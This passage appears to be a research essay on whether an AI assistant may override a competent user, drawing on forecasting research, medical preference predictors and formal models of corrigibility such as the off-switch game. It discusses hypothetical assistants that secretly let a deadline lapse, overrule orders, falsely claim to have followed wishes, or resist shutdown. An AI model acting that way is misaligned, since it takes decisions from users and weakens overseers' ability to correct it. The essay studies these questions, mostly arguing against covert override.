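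An assistant has room to improve on people's own forecasts. Levine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which predicted and experienced emotion had an average correlation of only 0.28. This means people's forecasts accounted for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in how they later felt. Good software could probably beat this at least sometimes, and in Ruth's example we assume that it does.

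Knowing about the impact bias isn't enough, though. Suppose Ruth's ordinary happiness is 5 out of 10, and she predicts 8 if she goes to Singapore and 4 if she stays. An assistant that knows people exaggerate might move both forecasts three quarters of the way back to 5. It would then predict 5.75 if she goes and 4.75 if she stays, so the forecast for going is still higher. Moving both forecasts toward 5 by the same proportion can never reverse their order.

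The correction could still matter, because Ruth now stands to gain one point instead of four, and she might not think that worth a house. The order could also change if she would adapt to some things and not to others. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) identifies chronic pain and mental illness as conditions that are hard to adapt to and whose burden people therefore underestimate. If moving away from her friends were likely to bring on a depression, Ruth might be underestimating the cost of going while overestimating its pleasures. To justify an override, the assistant has to know how Ruth in particular would fare in each place, not just that people in general forecast badly.

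### Whether she is choosing in order to feel good

Ruth has always meant to live abroad once, and she may want to do it even if it makes her less happy. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose book *Transformative Experience* (2014) began a large debate on choices like this, holds that people can value an experience for what it reveals to them, whether or not they enjoy it. Someone who wants to find out what living in Singapore is like would learn part of that from a miserable February there.

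The two lives may also be what philosophers call "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. A slightly higher salary would settle a choice between exactly equal lives, but not between lives on a par. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, notes that career choices are often like this because they weigh different kinds of value against each other. On the view he adopts, a person facing such a choice can create a new reason for one option by committing to it.

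An assistant would find this hard to detect. In Villiger's example, someone for whom tennis and soccer are on a par commits to tennis. She then keeps choosing tennis, and her behaviour looks exactly as if she had preferred it all along. An assistant that reads ten years of Ruth's life at home as a settled preference for home may be mistaking a commitment for a preference. It would then treat her decision to leave as an error about what she likes, when she has committed herself to something else.

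Feelings can still matter. If Ruth said she was going because she was sure she would be happier there, a good forecast to the contrary would undermine her reason for going. So the strength of the argument depends on why she wants to go, which the assistant could ask her.

### Whether her later feelings are the right judge

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined a closely related premise in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad they did it, and this reasoning is often sensible. If you know that tomorrow you will be glad you stayed in and worked on your paper, and would regret having gone to the movies, you have some reason to stay in.

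Harman shows that the same reasoning can fail even when the forecast is correct and the later gladness is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a baby. If she has it, she will love the child and be glad she did. It does not follow that she should have a baby at fourteen instead of waiting. In another case, parents are deciding whether to treat their baby's deafness. If they don't, they will come to love the person their child grows up to be, whose life deafness has shaped, and will be glad they didn't treat it. That doesn't show they were right to withhold the treatment. In both cases, the later gladness comes from attachment to a particular person or life that the choice brought about. The chooser did not have that attachment when deciding, so it couldn't have been a reason for the decision.

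Adaptation to disability is the clearest case. A woman who loses the use of her legs may, years later, be about as happy as she was before and value the life she has built. A surgeon who paralysed her would still have wronged her, even if he had correctly predicted this. But knowing how people adapt can help patients choose. Wilson and Gilbert point out that patients with severe digestive disorders may choose worse treatments because they underestimate how well they would adjust to an ostomy bag, which collects waste through an opening in the abdomen. Doctors therefore have good reason to tell patients how others have adjusted, but that doesn't justify operating on a patient who refuses.

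Ruth's assistant predicts regret rather than gladness, and regret is probably better evidence of whether a choice was good. People try to make the best of what they have chosen, so they can easily end up glad of a bad choice. If Ruth still wishes she had stayed after a year of trying to make Singapore work, her regret deserves some weight. But she might also regret going because the company collapsed in its eighth month, which would not make her decision a bad one given what anyone knew at the time.

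The same tendency to make the best of things creates a worse problem for an assistant that overrides people, because they may end up grateful even for a bad override. Suppose the assistant lets the deadline pass and Ruth stays. She will probably find reasons to be content at home, and a year later she may well say she is glad. Wilson and Gilbert report that people often don't notice how much they have done to bring about their own unexpected contentment, and credit it to a powerful and benevolent outside agent. In their example, an employee who is transferred somewhere undesirable is surprised to be happy and thanks God, much as Ruth might thank her assistant. If people adapt to most outcomes, their later gratitude will make most overrides look right, including the bad ones, and an assistant that learned from it would override more.

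### Choices that change the chooser

Paul herself goes further, arguing that some experiences teach you something you could not have learned without having them, and also change what you care about. Her main example is becoming a parent. Before you have a child, you cannot know what it will be like for you, so you cannot assign it a value and compare it with remaining childless. Having one may also change the values you would use to make the comparison. So you cannot decide by the usual method of weighing outcomes.

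Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, reasoned that if transformative experiences are uniquely hard to imagine, people should predict their happiness after them especially badly. To test this, they sorted the studies in Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that people did no worse with transformative events, with an average error of 0.706 standard deviations compared with 0.697 for other events. But only four studies covered transformative events, while 44 covered others. The statistical test also treated the 5,030 participants as its units, which makes the result look much more precise than four studies allow.

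Villiger argues that a machine can't make up for what Paul says people can't imagine. He considers a system that predicts someone's values from her own emails, posts and messages. To predict how she will value parenthood from the number of baby videos she watches, the system needs a general rule drawn from other people, such as that those who watch more of them value parenthood more. It could instead use a rule drawn from her own past, such as that she tends to enjoy the options she writes about warmly, but that rule wouldn't come from any experience of parenthood. Villiger concludes that the prediction can't both concern the new experience and rest on her own values.

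This seems too strict if the only question is whether the forecast will be accurate. The speed daters' forecasts also rested on another woman's experience, and this made them more accurate. Villiger's argument is more convincing where he grants that the forecast is accurate. Suppose the assistant knows exactly how Ruth will feel in Singapore and how her values will change. Perhaps she now prizes independence, but after two years there she will care more about being near old friends. She would then regret the move by a different standard from the one she used in choosing it. How much weight each standard should get is a normative question that more data about Ruth can't answer. The point counts equally against an assistant that favours Ruth's future self and one that favours her present self simply because it can predict her better.

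Moving to Singapore is a milder case than parenthood. Ruth has lived alone, started new jobs and been homesick before, so she can imagine much of it. Her assistant's forecast therefore has some value, but it is least useful where her regret would come from having become a different person.

### Whether a mistake costs her the decision

Professors misjudge how they will feel five years after being denied tenure, and people in relationships misjudge how they will feel two months after a breakup. If errors like these removed the right to decide, hardly anyone would be entitled to choose a career or leave a partner. Someone who defends overriding people's choices could limit it to grave mistakes that somebody else can foresee much better. But then the justification would rest on that other person's superior knowledge, and whether such knowledge confers any authority is a separate question.

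Villiger cites a more careful proposal by the bioethicist Ben Schwan, who suggests that a prediction might help justify overruling even a competent patient if their decision conflicts enough with their deeper commitments. This standard depends on a person's commitments rather than their future feelings. It might well favour letting Ruth go, since living abroad is one of her oldest commitments.

People can also correct some of these errors and still make the choice themselves. Football fans made more moderate forecasts of how they would feel after a win or loss when they first thought carefully about everything else they would be doing that week. Ruth could likewise think through an ordinary Tuesday in Singapore, or read what other people who moved there said a year later. She may refuse, as most of the speed daters would have, and this is the biggest problem for anyone who hopes that information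 will be enough. Her forecast would then be worse than it could have been, as people's forecasts are for most of their decisions.

Quietly letting the deadline pass would be worse than openly refusing to act, because Ruth would believe she had chosen Singapore and been unlucky with the paperwork. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting" for choices that are transformative and irrevocable and that leave the person aware of the path not taken. It warns that AI can preserve the appearance of such a choice while weakening the person's capacity to make it.

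The job and the house call for different treatment. Ruth can resign, so a forecast that she will be unhappy in the job is a weak reason to stop her from trying it.

Renting out the house for a year, the obvious cautious advice, would keep Ruth's options open but might not make her happier. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often more satisfied with choices they can't reverse, because they stop comparing and make the best of them. If Ruth still owned the house, she might spend the year wondering whether to go back to it. But an assistant shouldn't recommend selling for that reason, since she would probably come to accept the sale whether or not it was wise.

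## What has medicine learned from predicting patients' wishes?

Doctors and families act on predicted wishes every day. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital cannot make their own decisions when an important one comes up. Somebody else then has to decide, and people in medicine have argued for decades about how. Nearly all of that argument concerns patients who, unlike Ruth, cannot answer a question, and that difference matters more than how accurate the predictions are.

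### Deciding as the patient would

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

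In many countries, a surrogate who decides for S should use "substituted judgment", choosing what S would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that it is right to act on the answer. If nobody knows enough about a patient's values to answer that question, or the patient was never able to form any, surrogates fall back on "best interests" and choose what would benefit the patient most. Substituted judgment is therefore meant to follow something close to S's informed preference, and the best-interests standard is meant to serve her interest.

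To find out how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, researchers describe a situation to a patient, such as lying in a coma on a ventilator after a stroke, and ask whether they would want treatment. They separately ask the surrogate to guess the patient's answer. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers, and that more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did better when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79%) than when it involved dementia (58%), a condition in which patients do need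 surrogates.

Earp and colleagues call surrogates' accuracy only slightly better than chance. That is a little harsh, since surrogates are right two times in three and guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. But an error rate of one in three is still worrying for decisions about life support.

The review found no benefit from discussing the patient's wishes beforehand in a one-off informal conversation, and surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a study in which surrogates became more accurate after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher, so the kind of conversation may matter.

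Some of the errors may occur because surrogates judge what would be best for the patient instead of predicting what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter who says her father would want the ventilator may mean that she thinks he should have it.

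### From people like S to S herself

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of the population about their circumstances, their attitudes and the treatment they would want in various situations. A model would then use characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would most likely choose. Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler saw three possible uses for the predictor. Its predictions could inform the discussion, set a default that the surrogate could simply reject, or set a stronger default that would stand unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values.

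Suppose 70% of young women with S's background would refuse long-term tube feeding. If the model can't distinguish among these women, it will predict refusal for all of them. It will be wrong about all of the 30% who wouldn't refuse, whose wishes are unusual for their group, and S may be one of them.

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version called the P4. They would further train a language model on S's own emails, posts and health records, and on any questionnaires or choice exercises she had completed. Developers could give medical material more weight by repeating it more often during training. Doctors and family could then ask the model what S would want, how sure she would be, and how much she would want her family involved. It might predict that S, unlike most women her age, would want the feeding to continue.

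*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that a tool that predicts a patient's wishes faces a dilemma, which depends on whether there is relevant evidence about the individual. Presumably a family that has the evidence doesn't need the tool, and a tool without the evidence can't help them. But a family may have evidence that it can't find. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example in which a model points to an email from 1990. A man wrote it after a friend's father had a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. A surrogate can read the email and judge how much weight it deserves.

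In early tests, machines have predicted patients' wishes about as accurately as relatives do. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports 70.5% accuracy for GPT-4, now an old model. A prototype by Starke and colleagues, which used a different kind of machine learning, reached 70.6% at best. In one of Cheng's experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

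Earp and colleagues hope for much more. They cite the interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues, and say that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers, which they did about 80% of the time. That makes the simulations' accuracy about 68%, the same as the surrogates' average. The match is a coincidence, since the questions were different, but the simulations give less reason for optimism than 85% accuracy would.

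### Would surrogates follow the prediction?

Earp and colleagues want the P4 to advise surrogates, who would still make the final decision. The accuracy figures for the early systems are for the machine alone and don't measure how well a surrogate would do with its help.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool is right 80% of the time and surrogates on their own are right 60% of the time. Surrogates who always copied the tool would reach 80%. If they adopted its answer in only one in four disagreements, chosen at random, they would reach 65% and lose most of the tool's advantage.

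Some critics of the P4 worry that surrogates would defer to it too much, because a family facing an agonising choice may find it hard to resist a machine's apparently definite answer.

Interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, point to the opposite risk. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Surrogates like these might treat a prediction as one opinion among several, or as irrelevant to their decision.

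Surrogates may also trust themselves too much. Someone who has been married to the patient for thirty years will naturally assume the machine is wrong when they disagree, much as the women in the speed-dating experiment preferred a profile to another woman's report. Surrogates also have to live with the result of a treatment decision. If predictors become clearly more accurate than surrogates, giving the final say to a human who knows the patient may make decisions less accurate, and hospitals that want surrogates to keep that authority will need a reason other than accuracy.

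### Is a correct prediction enough?

Several bioethicists, many of them writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, deny that following the predictor would respect S's autonomy, even if it is right about her. A survey of German physicians, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, describes two ideas of autonomy that help to explain the dispute. One is sovereignty, meaning that patients form and express their own decisions. The other is authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's preferences. A good prediction can support authenticity but not sovereignty.

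Some critics object to relying on what *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* calls "naked statistical evidence". Courts don't convict a man because most people like him are guilty, and these critics think it is similarly wrong to let S die because most women like her would want to. The P4 largely avoids this objection because it uses evidence about S herself. Critics of the original predictor also objected that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences, and this might apply to the P4 too. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't demand that relatives appreciate those reasons. If S told her husband that she would refuse tube feeding, he could report it faithfully without understanding why, and few people would think he had failed to respect her.

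Another difficulty, raised by Jakob Mainz, is that patients may care how others work out their wishes. S might hate the thought of anyone reading her messages to decide whether she lives. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the tool in advance or exclude particular data, but this only helps those who plan ahead, and S is in her position because she didn't.

I think these replies are good enough to justify using a predictor for patients like S, if it proves accurate. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, makes the more basic objection that respecting autonomy requires a person's actual consent. If it required only giving people what they would prefer, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it. Annoni argues that this would plainly wrong her, so respecting her autonomy can't consist in matching her preferences.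 He would justify predictors on other grounds, such as honouring the patient's identity and relieving the family.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025) that respect calls for different things in different circumstances. When patients are competent, their current choices have "clear priority", and deceiving them undermines those choices however well the deception fits their values. When patients can't choose, doctors should look to any advance directive (instructions the patient left while competent) and then to the patient's broader values. They add that Annoni's stricter standard would also rule out accepted practices such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

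I find the reply persuasive about unconscious patients. But it also shows that the leading advocates of personalised prediction agree with Annoni, their sharpest critic, on the point that matters for Ruth: a prediction, however accurate, can't replace the decision of someone who can decide for themselves.

### When the patient can answer

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for putting a patient's explicit decision ahead of an inferred preference. The decision is usually better evidence of what the patient wants, and making it is an act of self-determination.

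The first reason doesn't help Ruth, because we have assumed that her assistant's forecast is better evidence than her word. The second reason doesn't depend on how accurate the forecast is. Funer and Hempeler take it from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that a competent person's choice under informed consent is "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference."

A pollster who could predict every voter's choice perfectly would still have no right to fill in their ballots, because a ballot is the vote itself, not evidence of how someone would vote. *AI preference prediction and policy making* (Lim and Savulescu, 2026) makes a related distinction between using AI to learn what the public wants and using it as part of the decision procedure. It suggests that officials could use predictions to screen policies for likely objections, check their own beliefs about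 what the public would accept, and help justify proposals. Officials who did this would be better informed, and voters could still remove them from office.

A prediction can also become a decision if the person adopts it. Earp and colleagues (2026) discuss letting a P4 fill in an advance directive for a patient who is still competent, who would then edit or approve it. Her approval would turn the text from a guess about her wishes into her instruction, even if the wording stayed the same. The project has since moved further in this direction. In *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the National University of Singapore now describes the tool as a "patient co-pilot" that shows people which of their values lie behind each recommendation and where those values conflict.

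A patient with a morbid fear of needles makes the contrast especially clear. Earp and colleagues (2026) say that a predictor should look for her deeper values, so doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs from her once she is incapacitated just because the fear stopped her from consenting before. Now suppose she is awake and competent, and refuses the drip. A prediction that the drip fits her deeper values would be exactly as accurate as before, but it would no longer entitle anyone to put a needle in her arm. (A phobia might be so severe that she couldn't weigh the decision at all. How voluntary a choice has to be is a separate question.)

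The law in England and Wales takes the same position. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make a decision unless someone shows otherwise. A person lacks capacity if, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Under the Act, nobody is to be treated as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision." An alarming choice may be a reason to check someone's capacity, but it doesn't prove they lack it. Someone else can decide for a patient only after establishing that the patient lacks capacity. They must then act in the patient's best interests, and must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values when working out what those interests are.

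Ruth would pass this test easily. She understands the offer, remembers it, has weighed it and has said yes. The test does not depend on whether somebody else could predict her regret better than she can. If it did, a good enough forecaster could make all of us legally incapable without any change in our minds.

### Where the comparison with medicine stops

Medicine protects refusals most strongly. A competent patient can turn down an operation, but can't oblige a surgeon to perform one the surgeon thinks is wrong for her. Ruth, though, is asking her assistant to do two things. The medical rule therefore counts heavily against an assistant that secretly lets the deadline pass, since this takes a decision away from her and resembles Annoni's placebo. It counts less clearly against an assistant that openly declines to handle the sale and leaves her to call an estate agent.

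Medicine offers more support for relying on prediction when the principal can't be reached. If Ruth were unconscious after an accident and the offer expired tonight, someone would have to accept it or let it lapse, and her assistant's knowledge of her would be valuable. If she were only on a flight, the assistant should ask for an extension before guessing what she wants.

A competent patient's words also have to affect what happens, and software can fail at this without refusing anything. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how four language models advise doctors when a patient has stated a preference. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and newer models have since overtaken all four. Basu gave each model two cases, a patient with cancer and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case was run once without a stated preference and once with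 each of 12 statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was from 1 to 5.

Whenever a patient had stated a preference, the models' output described it as acknowledged, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. This is 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. The paper also gives a figure of 3% to 7%, which is inconsistent with its own index. For eight of the statements, Basu had specified in advance which way the rating should move. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved that way on all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude's on six each, and Gemini's on five.

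Basu considers this gap between acknowledgement and action a form of misalignment. The numbers probably exaggerate it. Four of the 12 statements were about things like wanting to hear all the options, which gave the models no reason to change how aggressive the treatment was. Claude and Gemini also started from an average rating of 2, so they could go down by only one point for a patient who wanted gentler treatment. The models produced the ratings themselves, and there were only two cases, with one run each.

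Basu tried two remedies. When GPT-5.2 was told to list the patient's values and explain how each affected its decision, its ratings moved slightly less than before. Making it score each treatment option against those values raised the number of correct movements from four of eight to five on the one case tested. None of the differences was statistically significant.

So an assistant's statement that it has taken someone's wishes into account is weak evidence that it has. Ruth's assistant could tell her it was following her instructions and then list the house at a price nobody would pay. A better test is to change the stated wish and see whether the recommendation changes too.

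## What do formal models say about obeying someone who knows less?

Medicine leaves a decision with a competent patient because it is hers to make. AI researchers have found another kind of reason to defer to a person, one that would hold even for a machine built only to produce good outcomes for her. This reason applies only if the machine is unsure what is good for her and she is a good judge of it, and both conditions are weakly met in Ruth's case.

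### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks what would give a machine a reason to leave the switch alone. In the game, a robot has a plan that affects a human. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human. It is unsure how good the plan would be for her, but she knows.

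Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrates it with a hotel booking, and *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through the calculation. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the idea and agrees, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0. Proposing is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice can veto the bookings that would be bad for her.

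In symbols, let U be the value of the plan to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting alone yields the expected value E[U]. Waiting for a human who always judges correctly yields E[max(U, 0)], because she stops the plan whenever U is negative. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's expected gain from waiting for the person's decision, compared with acting or stopping immediately, whichever seems better, is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. This result depends on her choice being connected to U, the plan's value to her. If the switch were flipped at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

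Rob still has an incentive to ask when he is highly confident, but it is small. Neth also considers a case where Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and so is 90% sure that Alice would like it. Booking without asking is now worth 40, and proposing it is worth 40.5. Her veto adds only 0.5 instead of 8, so even a small problem could cancel the benefit. For example, Neth points out that Rob might mishear her. On these figures, a 2% chance of mistaking a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, would make booking without asking the better choice.

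Neth has a second objection, which applies even if Rob hears perfectly. The result treats Alice's answer as free information, which in standard decision theory never makes an agent worse off in expectation. But an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases, or that isn't certain it will process the evidence correctly, can have good reason to refuse free information.

### When the person can be wrong

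Alice never makes mistakes about hotels, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They proved that when the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

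A simplified case shows how the robot's confidence and the human's reliability trade off. Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability q and −10 otherwise, where q is at least one half. The human judges it correctly with probability p, whichever it is. Acting alone yields

10q − 10(1 − q) = 10(2q − 1).

If the robot defers, she approves a good plan with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, which yields

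10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1).

The difference is 10(p − q), so deferring is better only if p is greater than q. In the table, the human is right 80% of the time.

| Robot's confidence in the plan (q) | Acting alone | Deferring | Chance the plan is good after she vetoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 5 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 7 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 96% |

The last column, calculated with Bayes' rule, shows why. When the robot is 70% confident, her veto is strong enough evidence to change the robot's decision. At 99%, the veto lowers its confidence by three points, and a robot that cares only about outcomes would go ahead despite her veto.

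Ruth's assistant is in the middle row. Suppose it plans to keep the house and is 90% sure that this would be better for her, which is a stronger claim than its forecast of regret. Deferring would then be the better choice only if Ruth were right about such things more than 90% of the time. Even this overstates the case for deferring, because the table assumes that the robot set its confidence before hearing from the person, whereas Ruth's assistant made its forecast after she told it to sell. If it has already taken her instruction into account, hearing her repeat it gives it no new information.

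Unequal stakes can change the answer. If the plan gains G when it is right and loses L when it is wrong, deferring is better when p(1 − q)L > (1 − p)qG. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.9, that means L must be more than 2.25 times G. Refusing to sell the house tonight does little harm if the assistant is wrong, since Ruth can sell next month, but letting the job offer lapse could lose her something she can't get back. So the same forecast could justify delaying the sale but not letting the offer lapse.

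For a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, and π′ measures how steeply it rises as the plan gets better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in her choice, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More doubt than that made it easier to correct but worse at its job, so designers can't simply make it less sure of itself to keep it obedient.

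The formula's reliability depends on how it models human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly used a "noisily rational" human, who errs less often as the stakes rise. If her noise parameter is 2, she wrongly vetoes 38% of plans worth 1 to her, but less than 1% of plans worth 10. On that assumption, Ruth would hardly ever be wrong about her house. But people misjudge how they will feel about major losses, such as losing tenure or a partner. A more realistic model would probably give the robot less reason to defer on big decisions.

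### A robot that treats orders as evidence

The off-switch game lasts one round, but Ruth's assistant has served her for ten years. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when a robot learns about a person from many orders. Their model is a "supervision POMDP". A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. In each round, the human orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses its own action.

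Each action has features, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of them. For flights, the features might be price, length and departure time, and Ruth's weights would measure how much she cares about each. She knows her weights but sometimes picks a worse flight by mistake. The robot doesn't know her weights and must infer them from her orders.

Milli and colleagues defined the robot's obedience in round n as the probability that it does what the human ordered. They defined its autonomy advantage as the average amount by which its own choice beats the order:

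Δₙ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)],

where R is the value to the human. This Δ compares the robot's choice with obeying, whereas the earlier one compared waiting with not waiting. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of exactly zero, so it can never do better than the person giving the orders.

They proved that the optimal robot takes the best action under its average estimate of the weights, and that on average this does at least as well as obeying. They also proved that this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never errs, each of her orders is the best action under every set of weights the robot still considers possible, so it is also best under their average. If she does err, the robot eventually learns her weights well enough to recognise a mistake and disobey.

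The simulations had 10 actions and 10 features in each round, with a noisily rational human. As the robot learned, its autonomy advantage rose toward the maximum possible, and its obedience fell until it followed an order only when that order was the best one available. Robots learned more slowly from humans who made more mistakes, but eventually gained more by overruling them. With ten years of Ruth's correspondence to learn from, her assistant would resemble the least obedient robots in the simulations.

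The robot's behavior also depends on how it estimates the weights. Maximum likelihood, a simple method, picks the weights that make the human's past orders most probable. A robot using it obeys her first order as long as some set of weights would make that order best. Misjudging how error-prone she is doesn't change its actions, because that mistake scales all the weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions the same. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property. It does best when its assumptions are right, but a designer who doubts those assumptions has reason to prefer maximum likelihood.

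### Missing features

All of this assumes that the robot knows which features the human might care about. Suppose it knows of two, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. No set of weights makes the middle action better than both others, so if the human orders it, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and do something else. But she may have ordered it because of a third feature missing from the robot's model.

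When Milli and colleagues hid features from the robot, it obeyed less than it should have. Its autonomy advantage could become negative, which means the human would have been better off if the robot had always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model. It still eventually reached the maximum advantage because it learned to ignore the irrelevant features. They concluded that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

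Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made a similar criticism of the off-switch result. The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In Carey's examples, the robot loses its incentive to follow a shutdown command because programmers made errors in specifying what the human might value. He argued for systems whose obedience depends on fewer things being correct, perhaps only one small module that engineers can verify.

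Milli and colleagues suggested a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always find that it would have. If the robot would have disobeyed more than a small fraction of the orders, its list is probably incomplete, and it should go on obeying. Robots that used this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

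Ruth's assistant might pass such a test and still be wrong about Singapore. In the simulations, every feature varied in every round, so a feature missing from the model kept affecting the human's orders. But Ruth's wish to live abroad once in her life has no bearing on dinner reservations or car insurance. Her assistant's model could leave out that wish and still fit ten years of routine orders almost perfectly, until she tells it to sell the house.

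At that point, her behaviour might not reveal which of them is mistaken. On AXRP, Filan asked Dylan Hadfield-Menell whether a robot could distinguish a human who is being irrational from one who cares about something the robot can't see. He replied that in at least some cases it could not. A pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what someone does next might be the anticipation of ice cream, which she wants, or the trigger for a tic, which she would love to be rid of. Observation can't settle which it is without some assumption about what counts as wanting. Hadfield-Menell's rule of thumb is that a robot should calculate when to defer only if its designers have identified the relevant features well. Otherwise it should simply defer, at least for a long initial period, because a robot that optimises with features missing can end up "confidently wrong".

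### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a more general objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. If a machine obeys because it can learn from the human, it loses that reason to obey once it has nothing more to learn. It may also foresee this, and so have a reason to resist being switched off beforehand.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with the example of an AI that has three theories of what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone lunges for the off switch. The AI can now rule out blue paperclips, but a guess between the other two theories has only a 50% chance of being right. It may expect a better result from letting the humans switch it off and pursue what they really want. Yudkowsky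 argues that the AI would do better still to stay on, find out which theory is right and then act on it.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, modelled a small version of this problem as a game with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and one worth +1. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. It should obey if the game has only one round, but with 99 rounds left it does better to skip the round, stay on and propose the second action. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", can fix this, because the robot can then take "off" to mean that nothing else it might propose is worth having. They also found that the robot has less reason to consult her if giving feedback is a burden, as it would be if a household robot asked permission before picking up each mug.

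Russell replied to Yudkowsky that "stay on and keep observing" is itself a plan, so the off-switch result applies to it too. Unless the AI is already certain what the humans will decide, it does better to announce the plan and let them veto it. He also objected that the paperclip AI is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given the truth zero probability at the start. If their starting assumptions were only slightly off, so that the AI delivered 99.9% of what people could have had, the result would probably still be far better than people could manage alone.

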